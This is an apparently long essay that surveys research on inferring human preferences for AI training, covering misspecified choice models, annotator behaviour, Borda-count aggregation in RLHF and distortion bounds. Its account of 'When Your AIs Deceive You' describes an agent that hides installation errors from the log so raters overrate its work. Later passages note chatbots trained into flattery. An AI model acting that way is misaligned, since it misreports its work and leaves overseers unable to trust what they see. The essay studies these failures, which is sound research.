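Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured what happens when a designer uses the wrong choice model. They simulated people with various biases, assigned them reward functions, and tried to recover those functions. They could not have run the same test on real people, because nobody knows a real person's reward function, and inferring it would require a choice model.

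One of the simulations takes place on a frozen lake, represented by a five-by-five grid. A walker slips sideways on one move in five, loses 10 points if she falls into a hole, and earns between 0 and 4 points for reaching either of two reward squares. In one example, a walker who plans no more than four steps ahead heads for the reward at the bottom of the grid because the one at the top is too far away for her to consider. A designer who assumes she is roughly rational infers that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one.

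A simplified calculation shows how badly this can go. Suppose the designer knows that one square is worth 4 points and the other 1, and thinks each arrangement equally likely. If she ignores distance and slipping and sets β to 1, then

P(bottom, if it is worth 1) = 1/(1 + exp(3)) ≈ 0.05

P(bottom, if it is worth 4) = 1/(1 + exp(-3)) ≈ 0.95.

After one walk to the bottom, the designer is 95% sure that the bottom square is worth more, and after two, 99.8% sure. But the short-sighted walker goes to the bottom whichever square is worth more, so the walks contain no information about that and the designer should have stayed at 50%. If the top square is worth more, each further walk makes the designer more confident of the wrong answer.

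The inferred reward can therefore end up worse than the designer's initial guess. This happened in some of the simulations where Chan and colleagues treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational, and in those cases the designer would have done better to ignore the behaviour.

Biased behaviour can reveal more about a person's preferences than better-planned behaviour, if the designer models the bias correctly. In a driving simulation, Chan and colleagues compared drivers who planned three, five or seven steps ahead and who cared about speed to different degrees. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way however much they cared about speed, so watching them revealed almost nothing about that preference (an information gain of 0.004, where certainty would be about 1.39). Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared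 enough about speed, and watching them gave an information gain of 0.696.

In many of the simulations, assuming the right kind of bias but the wrong strength gave better results than assuming Boltzmann rationality. Even mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another did better. This helps designers, because guessing that people are short-sighted is easier than measuring how short-sighted they are. But each simulated person had only one bias. Real people have several at once, so a designer who corrects for short-sightedness may still miss the others.

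### How much damage a small mistake can do

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that a nearly correct model of how people choose can still lead to substantially wrong inferences about their preferences. They also proved that the error in the inferred preferences is limited under certain conditions.

The failure requires a very unusual person. In Hong and colleagues' example, she picks a number between 0 and 1, and a single parameter, also between 0 and 1, describes her preferences. She behaves exactly as the designer assumes, with one exception. If her parameter is below 0.001, she is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a number in a tiny interval around the one choice the designer observed. If the interval is a trillionth wide, she picks a number in it only about once in a thousand choices,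 so her overall behaviour hardly differs from the model. But the observed choice is overwhelming evidence that her parameter is below 0.001, and a designer who doesn't know about the quirk may infer something completely different. Hong and colleagues prove that such a person exists for any choice model and any set of observations, however closely her behaviour has to match the model, provided the actions are continuous. They also say that real people are unlikely to be like this, since the quirk has to occur exactly around the choices the designer observed.

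Their positive result is a bound:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between model and person.

The divergence is again the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity, which roughly requires that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward for chocolate never makes her switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues describe a simple navigation problem that violates this condition, even though it sounds hard to violate.

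A bound can also be too loose to be useful. To apply theirs to short-sightedness, Hong and colleagues use the discount rate γ, which is how much a reward one step away is worth compared with the same reward now. If the designer assumes γₐ and the person's true rate is γₜ, they show that the divergence is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γₐ - γₜ| / ((1 - γₐ)(1 - γₜ)).

With four actions, a largest reward of 1, an assumed rate of 0.99 and a true rate of 0.9, this comes to 720, which guarantees almost nothing.

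The experiments are more encouraging than the formula. In grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, small simulated biases caused only small errors in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. As the researchers shifted their choice model from near-perfect play towards the way people actually played, they estimated more accurately where the players were trying to land. This test was easy because the researchers merged the ten players into one average player and had only one unknown number to infer.

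Skalse and Abate (2023) studied what a designer can guarantee without special conditions, and found that it depends on the kind of mistake. The optimality model tolerates no error at all. The Boltzmann model tolerates some error, and correctly identifies the best course of action for anyone who, in every situation, takes the best action more often than any other and takes each of the others at least occasionally. If the designer also needs to rank all the other courses of action, the only mistake she can safely make is about β, which represents how erratic someone's choices are. Getting β wrong leaves the ranking intact and changes only the unit of the person's utility scale, which matters when the designer combines that person's preferences with other people's.

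A mistake about the discount rate is more serious. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that even a tiny mistake can make the inferred reward function badly wrong. The paper measures error on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two reward functions rank every course of action in the same order. A designer who assumes the wrong discount rate cannot guarantee an error below 0.5.

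The proof relies on rewards that cancel out. Suppose a reward function gives a traveller 990 points for entering an airport lounge and takes away 1,000 when she leaves one step later. If her discount rate is 0.99, the visit is worth

990 - 0.99 × 1,000 = 0,

so it has no effect on what she does. A designer who assumes this rate cannot tell from her behaviour whether the lounge belongs in her reward function. But if her true rate is 0.98, the same visit is worth 990 - 980 = 10 points. Multiply both entries by 100 and it is worth 1,000. The inferred reward function may then consist mostly of a love of lounges that the traveller never had. Skalse and Abate prove the same kind of result for a designer who is slightly wrong about what the person's actions will lead to.

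These are worst cases. The designer's software need not pick the reward function with the imaginary lounge, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the set of reward functions might rule it out. They also criticise the bound that Hong and colleagues proved. It measures error by the distance between numbers, so a reward function with very small values counts as close to its exact opposite. It also assumes that a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true. Both criticisms weaken the theorem more than the experiments, where a wrong number meant something concrete, such as the wrong landing site. A designer can reasonably expect a better choice model to help, but she cannot prove that the preferences she has inferred are close to the real ones.

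Chatbot training mostly avoids the problem with discount rates, because annotators usually compare single answers rather than long sequences of actions. The problem matters more when people judge an AI agent that works through a task over many steps.

### Missing options and missing information

A choice also depends on what else was available. If a passenger takes a middle seat because the others have sold out, a designer who believes the whole plane was empty will think the passenger prefers middle seats. Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied mistakes of this kind and, according to Skalse and Abate's summary, found that the results can sometimes be catastrophic. Comparisons between two chatbot answers are fairly safe from this mistake because the designer supplies both options. Purchases and clicks are riskier because the designer often doesn't know which alternatives the person noticed.

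Raters may also see only part of what a system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses deliberately simple examples in which an AI agent runs commands on a user's computer to carry out tasks, and the human rater sees only a log of the output. The choice model in standard RLHF doesn't account for what the rater couldn't see.

Invented numbers show what can happen. Suppose a successful software installation is worth 1 to the user, a failed one is worth -3 and not trying is worth 0. The installation fails half the time, so trying is worth -1 on average and the agent should leave it alone. But the agent can also run the installation in a way that keeps error messages out of the log. The rater then sees a clean log every time. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that a clean log conceals a failure, she values the attempt at

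0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (-3) = 0.6,

and training rewards the agent for trying and hiding the errors. This stops only if she puts the chance of a concealed failure above 25%. *When Your AIs Deceive You* calls this deceptive inflation, because the agent's behaviour makes raters overestimate how well it did.

More suspicious raters cause a different problem. Suppose another installation always succeeds, and the user values success at 1 with a short log and 0.9 with a long one. A rater who thinks there is a 5% chance that a short, clean log conceals a failure values the short log at 0.95 - 0.15 = 0.8. Training therefore teaches the agent to prove its success with a long log, which the user likes less. The paper calls this overjustification. With these numbers, a rater whose suspicion is between 2.5% and 25% causes both problems, inflation in the first task and overjustification in the second. No level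 of suspicion avoids both, so raters would need to see more of what the agent did.

### Annotators who are teaching

Most of the evidence so far comes from proofs, simulations and games. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) reviews recent studies of human feedback, which suggest that annotators depart from the standard choice model in other ways too. Treiman and colleagues (2024 and 2025) found that people often change their answers when they believe they are training an AI system, and sometimes override their own judgement to teach it good norms. An annotator may laugh at a crude joke but still mark it down because she thinks a chatbot shouldn't tell it. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to her choices would score the joke as if she disliked it.

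This is not necessarily bad for the designer, who may care more about how people think a chatbot should behave than about what amuses them. But the two can differ, and the designer can't tell from a bare comparison which one the annotator had in mind. Buyl and colleagues (2025) found that annotators also have a lot of discretion in interpreting principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and that their judgements often vary. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that such judgements are more like answers to a survey than observations of stable preferences. If so, a designer should treat the wording of the question as part of the choice model. These findings concern how annotators answer, and alone they don't show how much worse the resulting reward models are.

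### Learning people's biases

One possible fix is to infer people's biases and preferences from the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules this out if the designer assumes nothing, so any such method needs outside information. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried two ways of supplying it. One was to learn how people plan from tasks where the designer already knows what people want, then apply this to tasks where she doesn't. The other was to start by assuming that people are nearly rational, then adjust that assumption to fit the data.

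Chan and colleagues report that the gain over assuming Boltzmann rationality was very limited. They say Shah and colleagues blamed this on their neural network, which planned less reliably than an exact calculation. Hong and colleagues cite Shah and colleagues as concluding that learning biases is difficult without prior knowledge. Chan and colleagues' own simulations suggest that a designer who knew the biases would gain a lot, so the idea may work better than this first attempt did. But each version of the method depends on its starting assumption. A designer who wants to learn how people plan from tasks with known rewards must find situations in which she can be sure what people want, and these are likely to be simpler than the situations in which she needs help.

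### Training people to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead keep the choice model and try to make people's answers fit it. Their participants watched pairs of short clips from a delivery game and said which clip in each pair they preferred. In the game, each move loses a point, each coin earns one, and reaching the destination earns 50.

In the usual choice model for such clips, called partial return, people prefer the clip with more points. In an alternative model, they prefer the clip with less regret, meaning fewer points lost through bad decisions. Suppose two clips of three moves each start ten moves from the destination. In clip A the driver picks up a coin but ends eleven moves away, and in clip B she drives straight towards the destination. Clip A earns -2 points and clip B earns -3, so the partial-return model gives a 73% chance that people prefer A. But the driver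 in A can finish with at most 37 points, compared with 40 in B, so her regret is 3, and the regret model gives a 95% chance that people prefer B. If someone picks B and the designer assumes partial return, the designer will infer that the person dislikes coins, because the coin is the only difference between the clips that could explain the choice.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that, without any intervention, people's answers fitted the regret model better than the usual partial return model. They then tried showing participants the relevant score for each clip, training them to calculate it themselves, and changing the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to one about immediate outcomes or the quality of decisions.

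| Intervention | Target model | Did answers move towards it? | Did the learned reward function improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the score | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Showing the score | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | Yes | No, it got worse |
| Training | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | Regret | No clear change | Yes |
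| New question | Partial return | Slightly | Yes |
| New question | Regret | Slightly, but not significantly | Yes |

The experiment that showed scores had about 40 people in each condition, but the others had only nine or ten. The researchers judged whether the reward functions had improved by how often they led to near-perfect play, without a statistical test. Changing the question takes little effort, but its effects are hard to predict. In a further experiment, in which tunnels sent the vehicle to random places, a question meant to steer people towards a third choice model moved them significantly towards the regret model instead.

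One worry is that this changes people to suit the software. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change only how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. Their experiments can't establish this, because the researchers told participants what every coin and move was worth. Someone judging a chatbot's advice about her marriage has no such point values, and weeks of training in how to judge answers might change what she values as well as how she reports it.

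Even if training doesn't change an annotator's values, answers that fit the designer's model better are not always more useful. Training people to follow partial return made their answers fit that model much more closely but made the learned reward function worse, which the researchers attributed to an identifiability problem. Training also makes the model's accuracy on held-back comparisons a less reliable check, because it partly measures how well annotators learned to answer as the model predicts. If OpenAI had taught ChatGPT's users to give a thumbs-up to whatever pleased them immediately, its choice model would have fitted their ratings better, but the chatbot would have kept flattering them.

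Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest also using their method to collect separate sets of answers to different questions. In their example, one set would show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and another that buying the ticket was a mistake. A chatbot's designer could likewise ask people which reply they enjoyed more and, separately, which would help them more, then fit each set of answers with a choice model suited to its question.

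## What is lost when many people's preferences are merged into one objective?

A designer with the right choice model for every annotator would still have to combine their preferences. In standard RLHF, engineers fit one reward model to everyone's choices, and the fitting procedure determines how much weight each person's preferences get.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes the usual set-up, in which each annotator has her own utilities and the same amount of random noise affects everyone's choices. The developer pools the choices, so the reward model learns what share of annotators preferred one answer to another, but not which ones.

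### A reward model is a voting rule

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count. In an election, the Borda count gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks lower. For chatbot answers, it is the chance that a random annotator prefers the answer to a randomly drawn alternative.

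Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. When the model fits the data as well as possible, no small change to an answer's score r(y) can improve the fit. This is true only if the model predicts the average win rate that the answer actually had:

average win rate of y = average over rivals z of 1/(1 + exp(-(r(y) - r(z)))).

The right-hand side rises with r(y), so an answer with a higher win rate must have a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

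If everyone has the same preferences, ranking answers by win rate also ranks them by utility. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows how the two rankings can differ when people disagree, using an example with three equally common types of user who want summaries of different lengths.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
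| B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The average user gets a third more from a short or a long summary than from a medium one. But if each type chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, then

P(medium over short) = (0.731 + 0.047 + 0.731)/3 ≈ 0.503.

B prefers short to medium by 3 points, while A and C each prefer medium to short by 1. The logistic curve flattens as gaps grow, so B's gap moves B's choices 45 percentage points away from an even split, and the smaller gaps move A's and C's choices 23 percentage points each. A's and C's combined shift of 46 percentage points slightly outweighs B's, so medium narrowly beats short when the choices are pooled. Medium beats long by the same margin, and short and long tie, so the reward model ranks medium first.

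In this example, the fitted score for medium is only 0.013 above the others, and a developer would need about 100,000 comparisons with each rival to reliably distinguish a 50.3% win rate from a tie. The example shows the direction of the error better than its likely size. However, Halpern and colleagues warn that training can magnify small score gaps if the penalty for moving away from the starting model is weak.

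Some designers may want this result. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring compromises that no group strongly objects to, a reasonable aim for a default that everyone has to share. Critics reply that it favours bland options over distinctive ones.

Borda counts also give people an incentive to exaggerate, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. A's users pick long over medium 95% of the time. If they pretended to be surer and picked it every time, they would get the long summaries they want, because long would then have the highest average win rate, at 0.506, against 0.498 for short and 0.495 for medium.

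The theorem assumes a reward model that can give every answer any score. Real reward models score all answers with the same parameters, so improving the fit for one comparison can worsen it for another. Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Ge and colleagues that a reward model built from a weighted sum of fixed features can rank one answer above another even when every annotator prefers the other.

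### The ranking depends on what annotators compare

An answer's win rate depends on which other answers it is compared with. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, half the users value three answers at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half value them at 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average, 5, and the third has the lowest. The second answer also has the highest Borda count if the third makes up 2% of the answers that annotators see. If the third makes up 4%, the first answer has the highest Borda count, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

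This matters for language models because they often produce many versions of the same answer. A reward model may then rank two answers differently just because a third answer appeared in ten paraphrases instead of two. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to answers with many near-copies. The designer still has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as near-copies.

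Shirali and colleagues also looked for these effects in Pew Research Center surveys. One question asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to seriously consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four answers from "very likely" (A) to "not at all likely" (D). The researchers estimated a reward for each answer among Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned to neither party. When all four answers appeared equally often, C had the highest Borda count, although each group ranked it only second or third. D had the highest average reward. Shifting 20% of the comparisons from some answers to others changed the Borda winner.

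The electric car case is less realistic than it sounds, because nobody has to choose one answer for the whole country, and estimating a single reward for each party treats disagreement among Republicans as if it were one person's indecision. The researchers' wider count, which covers 1,519 questions from 19 Pew surveys, is more informative. Changing the mix of comparisons could alter the Borda ranking on 306 of those questions and the top answer on 136. The ranking was therefore stable on about 80% of questions, but this may not hold for chatbots, which can write any number of answers, while survey questions offer only a handful.

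### Why more anonymous data does not help

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and slightly prefer answers without information about the Pell Grant, a programme for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps most users a little but seriously harms students who need the grant to afford college.

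Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, analyse a numerical case with the same structure. Suppose 70% of students prefer leaving the grant out, by 1 point, and 30% prefer including it, by 10 points. The share who choose to leave it out is

0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.00005 ≈ 0.512,

so the reward model favours leaving it out. The average student loses 2.3 points as a result. If the minority's gap were 100 points instead of 10, the average loss would be 29.3 points, but the share would still be 51.2%.

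Another group of students might all prefer leaving the grant out by 0.047 points. Each of them would also choose that option 51.2% of the time. A developer who collected one anonymous comparison from each of a million students could not tell which group the students came from. Yet leaving the grant out does a lot of harm on average in the first group and a little good in the second.

Shirali and colleagues prove that with at least two answers and two types of user, no amount of anonymous comparison data is enough to learn which answers have the higher average reward. Halpern and colleagues give the exception, a model in which the chance of choosing an answer rises in a straight line with the gap in utility. The share of votes then determines the average gap. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance rises along a curve, so mixtures of strong and weak preferences with different averages can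 produce the same share.

One way to estimate a population's average preferences is to assume, as Aouad and colleagues do, that people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. The answer that most people prefer in each pair then has the higher average utility, so their method fits the reward model to which answer the majority prefers rather than to the size of the majority. In a simulation with artificial users modelled on real people, where the symmetry did not have to hold exactly, the method cut disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%.

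That is a useful gain for a small change to the software, but the method fails in the case that makes the problem worrying. Students' preferences about the Pell Grant are far from symmetric, because a large group cares a little and a small group cares a great deal. The majority still votes to leave it out.

### How large the loss can be

A developer who can't find the best answer may still want to know how far short she could fall. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures this by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that a training method delivers. A distortion of 1 means that the method always achieves the best possible average, and a distortion of 2 means that users could get as little as half of it.

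They assume that every person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula with the same β, which measures how reliably people pick the better option. At β = 5, someone picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 in 99.3% of comparisons. When each user provides one comparison, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + exp(-β))/(1 - exp(-β)).

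This is about 1.08 at β = 1, 2.53 at β = 5 and 5.0 at β = 10. More reliable choosers make the problem worse because their choices stop reflecting how strong their preferences are. Someone who already picks the better answer almost every time can't pick it much more often when the difference matters more to them.

The proof uses a minority who care strongly about one special answer. At β = 5, suppose that about 2.5% of people value this answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while everyone else values it at 0 and all the others at 0.01. The minority's exact size is chosen so that every answer wins half its comparisons with every other. The special answer's average utility is 0.0247 and the others' is 0.0098, but the comparison data can't distinguish it from them. A method that uses only these data has to guess, and if there are many answers, it will almost always miss the special one.

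The same construction produces a larger loss when the utilities are not so small. If 39% of people value the special answer at 1 and the other 61% value each of the other answers at 0.3, all comparisons still split evenly, but the special answer has an average utility of 0.39 and each of the others has 0.18.

Gölz and colleagues compare RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback, a method that doesn't reduce comparisons to a score. It aims for a model whose answers people prefer to any rival model's at least half the time. Sometimes no single answer can meet this standard, because a majority prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Nash learning then produces a model that picks among the three at random.

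Nash learning achieves the minimum distortion given by the formula. RLHF does worse, even without a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Without that penalty, its distortion is at least about β when β is large, which is twice the minimum, but it never exceeds the square of the minimum. At β = 5, this upper bound is 6.42.

With such a penalty, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. A version of Gölz and colleagues' example at β = 5 has three answers, P, Q and R. A minority of 3% values Q at 1 and P and R at 0. The remaining 97% value R at 1, P at 0.2 and Q at 0. P's average value is 0.194 and Q's is 0.03, so P is more than six times as good. But Q beats R in 3.6% of comparisons, while P beats R in only 3.2%, so the reward model scores Q above P if nearly all the comparisons involve R. If the starting model also almost never writes R, the penalty prevents training from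 moving the model far towards R, and training shifts it from P to Q instead.

This can happen only if annotators see R far more often than the model writes it, as they might if the developer reuses comparisons collected for a different model. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when annotators compare answers from the starting model itself.

They also apply their results to Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to visitors' votes. The top-ranked model could be much less useful on average than a lower-ranked one. The site might make this worse by showing new and highly ranked models more often.

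These are all worst cases, so they show what a developer can't rule out, not what she should expect. Nash learning has the better guarantee, but it doesn't always find the best answer. In the summary-length example, medium beats both other lengths, so Nash learning and RLHF would both write only medium summaries. The best possible average there is 1.33 times what users get. On a scale from 0 to 1, that example has β = 4, for which the formula allows a ratio of up to 2.07.

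### The comparison hidden in the noise

Shirali and colleagues treat average reward as the goal and the Borda count as a departure from it. They have a good argument for this. Comparisons determine each person's rewards only up to an added constant, and Shirali and colleagues prove that only a weighted sum of the rewards gives a ranking that doesn't depend on those constants. They then weight everyone equally, but the rewards they add up already contain a comparison between people.

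C's reward is 1 point higher for a medium summary than for a short one. In a Bradley-Terry model, this means only that C picks medium over short 73% of the time. Suppose C felt the same about the summaries but answered more carefully, and picked medium 99.3% of the time. The model would then multiply C's rewards by 5. The average for medium would rise to (1 + 1 + 5)/3 = 2.33, while short and long would stay at 1.33. (Shirali and colleagues do not consider this variation.) Medium would then be the best summary by average reward too, as it would be with any multiplier above 2. Medium also wins under the equal-range rule, which sets everyone's worst option to 0 and best to 1, with an average of 0.5 against 0.33 for the other two.

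The claim that RLHF chooses the wrong summary therefore depends on how C's unit compares with A's and B's. Shirali and colleagues measure each person's rewards against the noise in that person's own choices, then treat the units as equal. Gölz and colleagues do much the same by giving everyone the same β. Their model implies that if two people choose between two answers with equal reliability, they gain equally from getting the better answer instead of the worse one. This resembles Edgeworth's proposal to count just-noticeable differences equally, and it has the same weakness.

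In these models, a noisier labeller is indistinguishable from one with weaker preferences. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that doubling a labeller's noise is equivalent to halving every difference in reward, so her accuracy on pairs she labelled correctly 90% of the time drops to 75%. When her rewards are added to other people's, her preferences then count half as much.

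The assumption of equal noise can be a problem when some people's judgements are noisier than others'. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much each annotator's judgements varied within the same theme, in a dataset of opinions about harm. Most annotators were more consistent than chance, but their consistency varied continuously, with no clear division between good and bad annotators.

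*Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) reports a snack experiment in which most participants never changed their answers to two questions over ten repetitions. Nine of them consistently ranked Fruit Snacks above 3 Musketeers and 3 Musketeers above M&M's, while six consistently ranked them in the opposite order. Much of the apparent randomness in the group's answers was stable disagreement between people. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model separately to someone who never changes her answer gives no finite best estimate of how strongly she prefers one snack to another, because a larger estimate always fits slightly better.

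Aouad and colleagues show that RLHF gives less weight to people whose choices vary little. They describe these people as those who "care most strongly (or have the most informed opinion)". Caring strongly and being well informed are different reasons for giving someone more weight, and a person may also answer consistently because she is careful or stubborn. They also overstate the problem when they say that RLHF ignores these people in the limit. Someone who always chooses the same way still gets a full vote in every comparison, but caring more can't increase its weight.

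This makes the Borda count look better than its critics suggest. Its limit on each person's influence is unfair to people with a lot at stake if consistent choices reflect strong feelings. But if consistency mostly reflects temperament, average reward gives consistent people too much weight, and the limit protects everyone else. We can't tell which is true from comparisons alone. The Pell Grant case is convincing because we know what poorer students stand to lose, not because they would answer a chatbot's questions more consistently.

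A developer can at least make the weighting explicit. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), which studies people's preferences about how robots should act, measures each participant's consistency on the same 20 scenarios and uses that score to weight their answers when combining everyone's. This is meant to reduce the influence of careless responses. Because the rule is stated, a reader who thinks it favours decisive people can object to it specifically.

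### Using only rankings

One reply is to avoid comparing how strong different people's preferences are. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) object to adding up people's rewards because a person's behaviour doesn't determine the unit in which her rewards are measured. They use only each person's ranking of policies, which are plans for what a system does in every situation.

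There are infinitely many policies, so it is impossible to count how many a person ranks below a given one. "Policy Aggregation" instead measures the fraction of the space of possible policies that she likes less. Its version of the Borda count adds up these fractions across people. Another of its rules, quantile fairness, picks the policy whose lowest fraction across people is as high as possible. The paper proves that some policy always beats at least 1/e, or about 37%, of the alternatives in everyone's ranking.

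Researchers tested rules for merging preferences on a simulated inspector who can watch only one of five warehouses at a time. In one version, five people each cared about a different warehouse, and the researchers scaled each person's losses by a random factor. They measured inequality with the Gini index, where 0 means everyone does equally well. Adding up rewards gave 0.44, putting the worst-off person first gave 0.29, and the Borda count and quantile fairness each gave about 0.02.

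This is a fair demonstration of how random scales affect a sum. But Alamdari and colleagues calculated inequality after setting each person's worst possible result to 0 and best to 1, so their evaluation relied on the comparison between people that their rule avoided. If the scale factors had represented real differences in how much people stood to lose, it might have been right to neglect someone with little at stake. The fractions also depend on how the designer describes the options, since splitting one action into two equivalent ones changes the space of policies.

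A rule that uses only rankings still involves a choice of weights. It treats moving past a given fraction of the alternatives in a person's ranking as equally important for everyone. Averaging people's rankings, as the CoVal researchers did, also gives the same weight to someone who finds the lowest-ranked answer dull and someone who finds it offensive. Ranking rules are most attractive where designers have no trustworthy evidence about how much is at stake for each person, or where equal votes matter in themselves.

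### Putting the worst-off first

*Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) reports that most attempts to combine values in AI use either a sum or a majority vote. In one study it describes, Bakker and colleagues trained a reward model to predict how much individuals would agree with statements meant to express a consensus. They combined the predictions by adding them, multiplying them, or using only the lowest one. All three methods did better than ignoring individual preferences.

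Halpern and colleagues explain why someone might not want to combine people's utilities by adding them. Suppose one answer gives everybody a utility of 2, and another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but the first answer scores higher if we multiply the utilities (4 to 3 for one person from each half) or look only at the worst-off (2 to 1). Many people would also prefer the more even result.

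However, choices between answers are a poor basis for helping the worst-off, because they reveal the gaps in utility between answers but not each person's level of utility. In the summary-length example, medium seems best for the worst-off, but adding 5 to all of B's and C's numbers makes long best without changing how anyone compares the lengths. To find out who is badly off, a designer could instead use information about people's circumstances.

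### Keeping track of who chose what

With anonymous data, we can't tell whether an even split comes from hesitation or disagreement. Knowing that two answers came from the same person helps us tell the two apart. If one person sees the same pair twice and repeats her choice, while others steadily choose the opposite, the population is divided rather than unsure. Shirali and colleagues show that linking pairs of comparisons by the same person is enough to correct part of the error in direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model without a separate reward model. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some further assumptions, two comparisons per person can reveal the full mix of types in a population.

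With a verdict from every type on every pair, a developer can do better by keeping only the unanimous verdicts. In the summary-length example, A, B and C all choose medium over short with probability

0.731 × 0.047 × 0.731 ≈ 0.025,

and all choose short over medium with probability 0.269 × 0.953 × 0.269 ≈ 0.069. Unanimous verdicts therefore favour short by 2.7 to 1, in line with average reward. This works because the odds multiply across people, which has the same effect as adding their rewards. But it throws away more than 90% of the data. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any method that trains the language model directly and reliably finds the best average must discard every comparison on which people disagree.

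They tried this with a version of the Llama 3 language model and three invented types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length conversations. Ordinary reward modelling agreed with the true average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, and training on unanimous verdicts raised this to 93.9%. For direct preference optimisation, the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%. To avoid wasting data, they resampled each type's simulated choice until all three agreed, which would be hard to do with real users. As a more practical alternative, they suggest fitting a reward model to each type and then averaging the models.

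Labels can therefore solve the problem of anonymous data, but they don't make people's units comparable. If C chose more steadily and C's numbers were five times as large, the unanimous verdicts would favour medium by 20 to 1. Halpern and colleagues mention response times as another clue to how strongly people feel. Response times might help to compare the strength of one person's preferences, but someone has to decide whether a quick answer from Ana means as much as a quick answer from Ben. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that arguments for adding up preferences typically assume that such comparisons are possible.

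### One model per person

When each user gets her own answer, a designer may not need to merge preferences. If A gets long summaries, B short ones and C medium ones, their average reward is 3, compared with 1.33 for the best single length. All three get their favourite, so the designer doesn't have to decide how a unit of C's reward compares with a unit of A's.

Few users provide enough comparisons to train a separate reward model for each of them. Halpern and colleagues describe two approaches that need less data from each user. Some developers group people by demographics or by patterns in their choices and fit a reward model to each group. Others model every user as a mixture of a few shared components, so that a handful of choices is enough to estimate that user's mixture. A system can also offer several different answers and let the user pick, which helps with new users whose preferences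 it hasn't yet estimated.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a more modest change that keeps one model but makes disagreement visible. Their reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. They trained it on Anthropic's data, in which some annotators had judged how helpful answers were and others how harmless. The ranges showed where the two aims conflicted, and penalising answers with uncertain scores made the reward model much less likely to prefer the harmful answers that users get by tricking a chatbot. A developer could similarly see from a wide range that the Pell Grant divides students, though not how much each side stands to gain or lose.

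For matters of taste that affect only the user, personal models seem clearly better than one compromise model for everybody. They do little to correct a mistaken choice model, since a personal model for someone who rewards flattery in the moment would learn to flatter her. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation can narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views. Shirali and colleagues add that a single policy may be better where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

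Personal models also can't settle conflicts over something people have to share. An airline's chatbot can give one stranded passenger a brief reply and another a detailed one. But if both want the last seat on the next flight, the airline still has to decide who gets it.

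## How much harm does an error in the specified values do?

Once a designer has combined people's preferences into one objective, software searches for whatever scores highest on it. Some errors in the objective do people very little harm, while others leave them worse off than if nobody had optimised anything.

Suppose a system divides a budget of 100 between two things, a and b, and people value the result at √a + √b. Each extra unit of a or b therefore adds less value than the one before. The system divides the budget very differently depending on its objective.

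| Objective | a | b | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| √a + √b (correct) | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 1.5√a + √b | 69 | 31 | 13.9 |
| 10√a + √b | 99 | 1 | 10.9 |
| √a | 100 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 1.01a + b | 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

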